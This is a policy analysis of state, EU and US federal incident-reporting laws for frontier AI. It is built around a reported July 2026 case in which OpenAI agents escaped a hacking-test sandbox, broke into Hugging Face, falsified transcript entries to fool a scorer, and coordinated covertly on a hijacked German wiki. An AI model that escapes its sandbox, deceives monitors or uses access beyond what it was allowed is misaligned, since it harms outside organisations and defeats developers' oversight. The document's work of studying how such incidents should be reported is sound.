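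Large developers must also send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the schedule, while in New York the regulator must agree to it. These summaries matter because the law requires a public report on a model only when the developer makes it available to others. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model that powered most of the agents in the July attack, so a quarterly summary may have been the only routine document about it that the state could expect. Because the duty covers "any assessment", a company that makes no assessment does not have to send a summary. The company's framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, but this only partly closes the loophole.

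Illinois requires similar summaries, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). From 1 January 2028, it will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety, have no financial interest in the developer, and assess the company's compliance with the law and its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving them. Such an audit might have revealed that OpenAI's incident-response leaders did not know about the agents' message board, but only if the auditor happened to look at how teams passed on warnings.

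New York also requires a large developer to file a statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement must give the developer's identity and contact details and, if it is privately held, its ownership. According to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, large developers will also share the department's costs of administering these disclosures.

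### Deadlines, contents and confidentiality

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
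| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

In California and New York, the 24-hour report goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, such as the police. This may not be the office that handles other reports.

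California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, a word that SB 53 does not define. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) is more precise. Its 72 hours run from when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois's deadline also runs from a reasonable belief, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A company that already has the facts should therefore gain nothing by delaying its decision on whether an event qualifies. The wording still doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. One team at OpenAI knew of the agents' message board weeks before the leaders of incident response did, and a regulator and a company could disagree about when "the developer" learned of it.

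California and New York require the same four items in a report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. For the July escape, this would have been enough:

- **Date:** 11–13 July 2026
- **Reasons:** the models used deception to get around our monitoring
- **Description:** during a test of hacking skills, AI agents left their sandbox and broke into another company's systems
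- **Internal use:** yes

Such a report does not include the cause of the incident, a list of affected parties or evidence. The developer may amend it after learning more but does not have to.

New York's law requires the new office to set up a channel for developers and the public to report these four items, and a confidential channel for the summaries of internal risk. California's portal already accepts both, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Public reporting could help in a case like July's, because Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did and could have described it, though it could not have named the developer.

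Incident reports are exempt from public records laws in California and New York. Officials can share them with other parts of government and must publish yearly figures without company names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. There are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which one had an unusual incident. Officials in Illinois may be less free to share information about internal use. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of what companies submit about internal use, since this information is the most likely to matter for national security.

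In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The penalties are small for the companies concerned. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer with the minimum revenue of $500 million. By comparison, the federal maximum for a related series of crash-reporting failures is about $139 million.

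Developers decide for themselves whether an event must be reported, so the state may depend on employees to report incidents that a company wrongly withholds. SB 53 bars companies from punishing staff who assess or manage safety risks for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously within the company.

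### The four kinds of critical safety incident

All three states define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. It is any of the following:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
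4. a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Under California's SB 53, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of OpenAI's best model, the company would not have to report the theft to the state unless somebody was hurt. The law's whistleblower protections define "critical safety incident" more broadly, so a theft of weights also counts if it results in property damage. An employee could therefore be responsible for handling a "critical safety incident", as the whistleblower provisions define it, that the employer does not have to report.

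The July escape does not fit any of the three categories that depend on harm. It involved an unsupervised cyberattack and models that evaded their developer's control, both part of the definition of catastrophic risk, but nobody was injured and no one has suggested that the damage approached $1 billion. OpenAI therefore had to report it only if it fits the deception category.

### Did the escape count as deception?

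Arnold and Llerena concluded in late July, soon after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, that the escape might meet one or more of the conditions but was far less clearly a case that met all of them. Much more evidence came out in August, and some of it strengthens the case for reporting.

**Deceiving the developer.** Arnold and Llerena thought this condition might be met, because the agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might just have used every means available, and nobody outside the company yet knew whether they had tried to hide their actions. The outside investigators have since found false entries in some transcripts and concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to deceive the automated scorer.

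OpenAI could argue that a scorer is not part of its "controls or monitoring", but this is weak because the agents expected the scorer to check for cheating. A better argument is that the false entries were small tests and, by OpenAI's own account, never affected the logs its monitors see. However, the definition covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques" to subvert monitoring, and it does not clearly require the deception to work. On the evidence from August, this condition is probably met.

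California's law excludes evaluations from incident reporting only in the deception category, and only when they are "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. If a model killed someone during a test, the developer would have to report it whatever the purpose of the test. Some journalists misread this exclusion and assumed that OpenAI did not have to report its models' escape because it happened during an evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, wrongly described reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

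Companies run tests meant to provoke deception, for example by giving a model a reason and a chance to lie. Without the exclusion, they would have to consider a report whenever such a test succeeded. ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking skills instead, and OpenAI had told the agents to exploit only the intended flaw. Arnold and Llerena considered this condition arguably met. Kodama and Chen had read the exclusion in the same narrow way in January, six months before the escape, so they could not have shaped their interpretation to fit it.

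Arnold and Llerena regarded **materially increased catastrophic risk** as the hardest condition to satisfy. Greater hacking skill makes an agent more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI models, and a break-in that does limited harm falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The argument for reporting the incident is that the condition requires increased risk, not actual harm. Hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that their developer did not notice for over a week, and a similar group could do far more damage by attacking a hospital network or a power company. However, the definition does not specify a baseline for the increase. If OpenAI already believed that its internal model could carry out such attacks, it could argue that the escape did not demonstrate an increased risk. The text also seems to require that the deception itself demonstrate the increased risk,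 and although the hacking was impressive, the false log entries that investigators found were trivial. A court could rule either way on whether OpenAI had to report the incident.

OpenAI therefore had a defensible, though not certain, reason not to file a report. Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that the test is circular. A developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the public faces a greater risk, until someone investigates, but the report is meant to supply the information for that investigation.

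The same problem affects the deadline. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its models to the break-in, so a 72-hour deadline counted from then would have fallen on 23 July. But if deception is what makes the event reportable, the company could argue that the 72 hours should start only when its staff found evidence of deception in the transcripts, which may have been weeks later.

### California's response

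On 10 August, a committee of the California State Assembly held a hearing on the attack. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

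Snow testified 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so the evidence of falsified transcripts was not yet public. The office's view carries weight because it receives the reports, but that view is not a court ruling, and the attorney general decides whether to sue. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, was more pessimistic about the law as a whole and told the hearing it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

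The attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation of OpenAI by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, mentions state laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights. Bonta could also use the binding security commitments OpenAI made when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025, which include an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. These laws and commitments do not depend on the definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53's rule that a large developer must follow its own framework does not depend on it either, so Bonta could ask whether OpenAI followed its framework when it let the test continue after the warnings in June.

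Other states have taken a similar approach. A coalition of states wrote to OpenAI in August and demanded that it stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack. Alabama, a member of the coalition, then began a consumer protection investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Investigators can obtain much more information than a four-item report contains, but such investigations start after an incident has become public, so California would not have learned from them about an escape that OpenAI kept secret.

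State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, defended it in July. He told KQED that he and Governor Gavin Newsom had worked hard to produce a "meaningful and impactful" bill that Newsom would sign, and that the work was not finished because AI keeps changing. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. By September Wiener was more critical of the veto and told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the escape. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

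The two positions are compatible, since a weak law can be better than a stronger bill that fails. But SB 53's main achievement in July was indirect at best, because OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily after Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, becoming the first major AI developer to request changes to it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the proposal would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation and, throughout development, to protect against models that circumvent security controls. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

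SB 53 does not exclude internal models from incident reporting, and its report form includes a question about internal use. The proposal would therefore mainly add a duty to monitor and a kind of incident that requires neither injury nor deception. The monitoring duty matters because OpenAI had software that could have spotted the agents in July but did not run it on the test.

The proposed definition fits the Hugging Face attack closely but fits some other failures poorly. When agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own services in early July, they had not yet compromised another organisation's confidential information. That was the last good opportunity to prevent the attack, but a regulator would have to rely on the word "could" in the definition to require a report at that point. The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police would fall outside the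 definition because it bypassed no security controls.

OpenAI's record gave people reason to doubt its motives. It opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as warning that the extra costs could form a "moat" against smaller competitors. OpenAI had made the same argument when it lobbied Newsom in 2025: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

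The argument that the law would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors has limited force while the law covers only developers of models above 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties only on those with revenue above $500 million. Small companies would be affected if legislators later lowered the thresholds. A more likely commercial motive is that a legal requirement would burden OpenAI's large rivals with safeguards similar to those it already had. OpenAI told the public that its safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Next Web also reports a more cynical interpretation from Business Insider, that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its unreleased models are while taking credit for restraint.

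These motives don't make the proposal a bad one. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the request. He thinks the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers, and that it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI. The company hopes compatible state laws will eventually become a national standard, although the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI on their own.

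The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and no amendment to SB 53's reporting rules passed. In September, Newsom instead ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. As his office describes them, neither law changes what developers must report.

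The Governor of California announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include broader incident reporting, state safety standards, and a power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

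On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to rewrite SB 53, with Bonta as a co-sponsor. It would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, revise the rules on critical safety incidents and lower the law's computing threshold to 10^25 operations (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). Unless legislators pass it or a similar bill, after another escape like the one in July a developer in California would again decide for itself whether its models had been deceptive enough to report.

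## EU incident reports for the most capable general-purpose models

OpenAI notified EU regulators of the break-in at Hugging Face, even though California officials concluded that their state's law did not require a report. Such cases fall under Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act, which applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed when training uses more than 10^25 operations). Providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

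Legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not this duty, which has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The Act does not say how many days "without undue delay" allows. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that gives numbers. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, sets these deadlines for a first report:

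| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, even by the model itself | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

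The limits of two, ten and 15 days resemble those for high-risk systems in Article 73, but that article has no separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches. The time limits for general-purpose models start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which can be well after it hears of the incident. OpenAI knew by 17 July that someone had attacked Hugging Face, but it connected the attack to its models on 20 July, so the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches would have ended on 25 July.

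A company has to report if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, even without proof. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service. If they had reason to suspect the agents, and if this counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report would have been due on 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

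The first report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that the model was involved, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. If the company doesn't know something yet, it must say so in the report. California requires far less, with only four items.

While an incident is unresolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must add an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and any safeguards that failed. It must also include relevant patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses. OpenAI never published the exact instructions it had given its agents, but those instructions would belong in a final report under the Code.

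An incident is resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The company makes that judgement first, and it affects the schedule. OpenAI could have chosen 29 July, when it shut down the last version of the internal model's family, or 26 August, when it described its new safeguards:

| Report on the July escape | If resolved on 29 July | If resolved on 26 August |
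|---|---|---|
| First report | 25 July | 25 July |
| Update, if the first report went in on 25 July | None | 22 August |
| Final report | 27 September | 25 October |

In August, the outside investigators' findings contradicted OpenAI's July explanation of why the agents attacked, and either schedule would have required OpenAI to correct it. Article 73 sets no deadline for a complete report, so the voluntary Code is stricter here than the binding rule for high-risk systems.

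### Records and the reporting template

Evidence may be lost, overwritten or scattered by the time a company learns of an incident, so signatories to the Code must collect relevant information in advance. They must also check outside sources, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and make it easy for users and other companies to report problems. They must keep what they gather for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

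The five-year retention period is ten times the minimum for high-risk systems' logs, but it applies to a different kind of record. The Code's incident commitment does not require a developer to store a transcript of every test. The five-year rule would cover a transcript that staff collect as evidence of a serious incident, but it might not cover one that nobody has examined.

In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template for the most capable general-purpose models. According to act legal, the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may reassure a company unsure whether it has to file. The template is separate from the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that this guidance concerns Article 73, so its draft definitions of "serious" harm do not automatically apply to general-purpose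 models.

### What signing changes, and what a breach can cost

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show they comply with the Act without following the Code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Signing gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but it also gives the AI Office a precise standard to hold the company to. If OpenAI took three weeks to report a cyberattack, it would miss the Code's five-day deadline, whereas a company that hasn't signed could argue that three weeks was not an undue delay.

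The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act but not for breaching the Code alone. But under Article 101 it must take commitments in the Code into account when it sets a fine. Since 2 August 2026 the maximum has been 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation under the American state laws.

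Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can also fine a company merely for refusing a request for information, misleading officials or preventing them from evaluating a model. This may be the more useful power, because the Commission can more easily prove that an answer was false than that an event was a serious incident.

### Was the July escape a serious incident?

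Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that similar incidents in the future may not be reportable. The case for a duty to report depends on details of the break-in that could easily have been different.

Article 55 uses the same definition of a serious incident as Article 73, and the harms that DLA Piper quotes from that definition do not include cyberattacks. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, but its glossary says the Act's definition prevails wherever the two conflict. OpenAI could therefore argue that the five-day limit applies only to breaches that also caused one of the listed harms.

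The attack on Hugging Face may have caused a serious incident as the Act defines it. Nobody died, and no critical infrastructure failed. Serious harm to property is possible but hard to show, since Hugging Face fixed the vulnerabilities and replaced the stolen credentials. The stronger argument concerns fundamental rights. If the agents used those credentials to read personal data about people in the EU, the intrusion may have involved a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The Act's definition doesn't require such a breach to be large.

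A signatory would take a considerable risk by relying on a narrower reading of the definition. The argument for that reading is that almost any intrusion exposes some personal data, so the broader reading would make almost any intrusion by an AI agent a serious incident, and legislators could have listed cyberattacks if they had wanted that result. But the Code's drafters, whom the Commission appointed to explain how providers can comply with Article 55, evidently thought that some breaches belonged in these reports. Their five-day category would have little purpose if it covered only events already reportable under another heading.

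### A model that never reached the market

The other difficulty is that Article 55 applies to models on the EU market. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal model that was never meant for release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the only one of the two models that is publicly available.

That 5% may be enough, because the Code requires a report if a model's involvement led "directly or indirectly" to the harm, and it sets no minimum share. The Code's definition of a model also generally includes its most advanced versions, even those with few or no safeguards. For a signatory, it would therefore be a weak objection that the agents weren't running on the product OpenAI sells because OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards for the test. It is harder to tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol led to the break-in or whether the internal model's agents would have managed without it.

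If only the internal model had taken part, the case for a duty would be much weaker. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models may fall under the Act even if their developers never release them. Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, partly supports this. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if this use does not affect people's rights. A model that writes code for a company's products might not qualify for this exemption, nor might one whose agents steal credentials from another company's systems.

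However, a recital can guide how a law is interpreted but cannot create a duty that the articles lack. Under the Act, placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use as part of a business, which agents do not do when they break into a company.

Article 2(8) gives OpenAI a further defence, because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers believe this puts the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic outside the Act. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. The agents did reach the real world, but an accidental escape from a sandbox fits that definition poorly.

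The exclusion is less of an obstacle for GPT-5.6 Sol if the model was already on the market, since the exclusion covers only what happens "prior to" that. OpenAI therefore had good reason to report the July escape, mainly because one of its public models took part and it had signed a Code that mentions cyberattacks. Neither reason would apply to an identical attack involving an unreleased model at a company that hasn't signed the Code.

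Developers usually test their most capable models before release and with fewer safeguards than customers get, so the law is least certain when a model's escape could be most dangerous. This uncertainty also gives a developer with doubts about a model some reason to keep using it internally instead of releasing it, although commercial pressure to release will often be stronger.

### The German wiki

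A second case tested the rule in an incident with no obvious victim. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. They used it to communicate with one another for two months and left about 18,000 messages, or roughly 300 a day, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026).

Outside researchers discovered this and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and called it misalignment, meaning that the agents had pursued something their developer did not intend. It also promised a framework for disclosing such events within weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Reuters as finding that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before speaking publicly.

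On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had filed an incident report and that the Commission took the matter "very seriously" (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). He said incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. He would not say when the report had arrived, so nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission can judge whether it was late.

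It's also unclear which reporting deadline would have applied, and The Next Web concludes that an event like this has no obvious one. Anyone may edit the wiki, so the agents didn't need to break in, and their takeover is hard to describe as a serious cybersecurity breach. Nobody has shown that they stole anything or did measurable harm. The owner might complain of property damage, but 18,000 unwanted posts on a dormant site would hardly count as serious. It's also unclear whether the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had placed on the market.

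OpenAI's report is therefore poor evidence that the law required the company to file. It may have filed as a precaution, or because the researchers were about to publish. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts, and the wiki case fits this.

The takeover was still worth reporting. Thousands of agents had allegedly ignored their instructions and set up a way to coordinate on a public website. Agents coordinated through shared messages again in the later attack on Hugging Face. A regulator who learned of the wiki in June could have asked OpenAI how it kept agents apart during tests. The Code requires providers to report a near miss like this to the AI Office only as background to a serious incident, after the harm has occurred.

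### The AI Office's enquiries

The Commission began by discussing the incidents informally with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Foo reported on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 2 August, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

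The Commission's first formal step was to request information from AI companies. By 26 August it had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

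On 9 October, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their systems. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Constantin. Virkkunen said that the AI Office's requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot escape.

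Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this on 14 October as an investigation of the two companies, but in early December a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any organisation based in the EU. Bloomberg had just reported that formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The distinction matters because fines come through formal proceedings. An implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets out how the Commission opens and closes them.

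A formal case may focus on risk assessment rather than late reporting. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That theory avoids the dispute over what counts as a serious incident, but the research exclusion and the timing remain problems. The break-in ended on 13 July, almost three weeks before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI could argue that the penalties do not apply to earlier conduct, although the duties had already applied for nearly a year. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failure, such as an inadequate risk assessment or an incomplete report, continued into August.

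Enforcement is also politically difficult. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement.

The AI Office also needs staff who can check what companies tell it. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who had led the work on its safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the whole Act. They expected the systemic-risk duties to cover only 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years.

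*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, criticises the EU's rules for not requiring an independent investigation after an incident. The Commission can, however, demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. In this case, the experts would need OpenAI to restore access to an internal model that it says it has withdrawn even from its own researchers.

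## Federal bills, White House demands and guidance in the United States

Congress has not passed a law that requires AI developers to report incidents, and California, New York and Illinois have written their own. The July escape increased the pressure for a national rule. In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the think tank CSIS, Mehta (2026) argued that the escape exposed deep flaws in the developers' cybersecurity and in US oversight of AI.

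### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with four co-sponsors. The bill would create nationwide duties similar to those in the state laws. Much of it predates the attack and comes from a discussion draft from early June. That draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident, while the bill gives them 72 hours.

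The bill divides developers into three tiers. Revenue and spending on AI development count over the previous 36 months, and a company must exceed both amounts to move up a tier:

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report on each new model it releases |
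| Large frontier developer | Also revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; send summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months; register and disclose its owners |
| Very large frontier developer | Also revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

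A laboratory that has spent $5 billion on a model but sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not need a framework or an audit. It would still have to report incidents and could be fined for failing to do so. California's law does not allow such fines for a developer with so little revenue.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would receive the reports and write the detailed regulations. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider more efficient training methods when setting the thresholds. This makes little sense, because better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computation, and only Congress could lower the thresholds in response.

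### What developers would have to report

The bill defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which again means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a frontier model
- a model's deception of its developer, in the same terms as the state laws

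The state laws require a report of stolen weights or loss of control only if someone died or was hurt. The bill drops that condition, which is its most important difference from them. OpenAI could avoid reporting the July escape to California because the agents injured nobody and the deception category is so hard to apply. To avoid reporting it under the bill, OpenAI would have had to argue that it never lost control.

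Because "loss of control" has no definition, the company could have argued that it had not lost control, since its staff were able to switch the agents off at any time and had just not noticed what they were doing. This argument is poor, because a developer that doesn't know its agents are attacking another company is hardly controlling them. The phrase is less clear for smaller breaches, such as an agent that opens one forbidden web page and then returns to its task. A definition that covered any escape from a sandbox would settle most of these cases.

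The 72 hours start when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If OpenAI learned such facts on 20 July, when it connected its models to the break-in, its report would have been due on 23 July. If it learned them on 27 June, when responders traced suspicious activity to the hacking test, the report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

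The report could be very short, since it must give only the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The bill does not require the "short and plain statement" of events that California does, although the Under Secretary may add items by regulation. It also does not require developers to keep logs or transcripts. They must keep audit reports, and very large developers must keep the materials that support each assessment for five years, but developers do not have to keep the record of a test run that no auditor has examined.

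Members of the public could also file reports confidentially. Hugging Face could have used this channel on 16 July. The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer but only "may" review one from the public, so an official could have left Hugging Face's report unread. Employees could use the channel too, but the bill does not protect them from dismissal. The June draft did, and the sponsors could easily restore that protection.

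The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that files 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. State attorneys general who opt in would receive the reports and could sue if the federal government does not.

### Audits and assessments

The annual audit for large developers resembles the one Illinois will require from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework and whether its internal controls work. The company must give the auditor timely access to records, staff and systems, but it may forbid note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

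This kind of audit can't help much if the framework is weak, because a company can fully comply with a framework that promises little. For very large developers, probably only a handful of companies, the bill therefore adds an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the safety measures are adequate. The organisation must report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time. The company then has 14 days to describe how it will correct any failings, and the organisation has seven more days to say whether the plan is adequate.

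The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. For example, a 1% chance of causing a million deaths equals 10,000 expected deaths, so on a simple calculation a model with that risk would pass if its developer expected it to save 10,001 lives through medical research. Few people would accept this, and an assessor might not either, but the bill sets no upper limit on the risk and doesn't explain how to estimate the benefits or the risk.

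The bill's more useful provision for incident reporting is the power to order an extra assessment at any time, including after a critical safety incident. After the July escape, OpenAI decided what the outside researchers could examine. Under the bill, a licensed organisation could demand unredacted records and would have to describe any limits on its access in its report. It could also investigate the missed warnings of May and June, which were outside the researchers' mandate.

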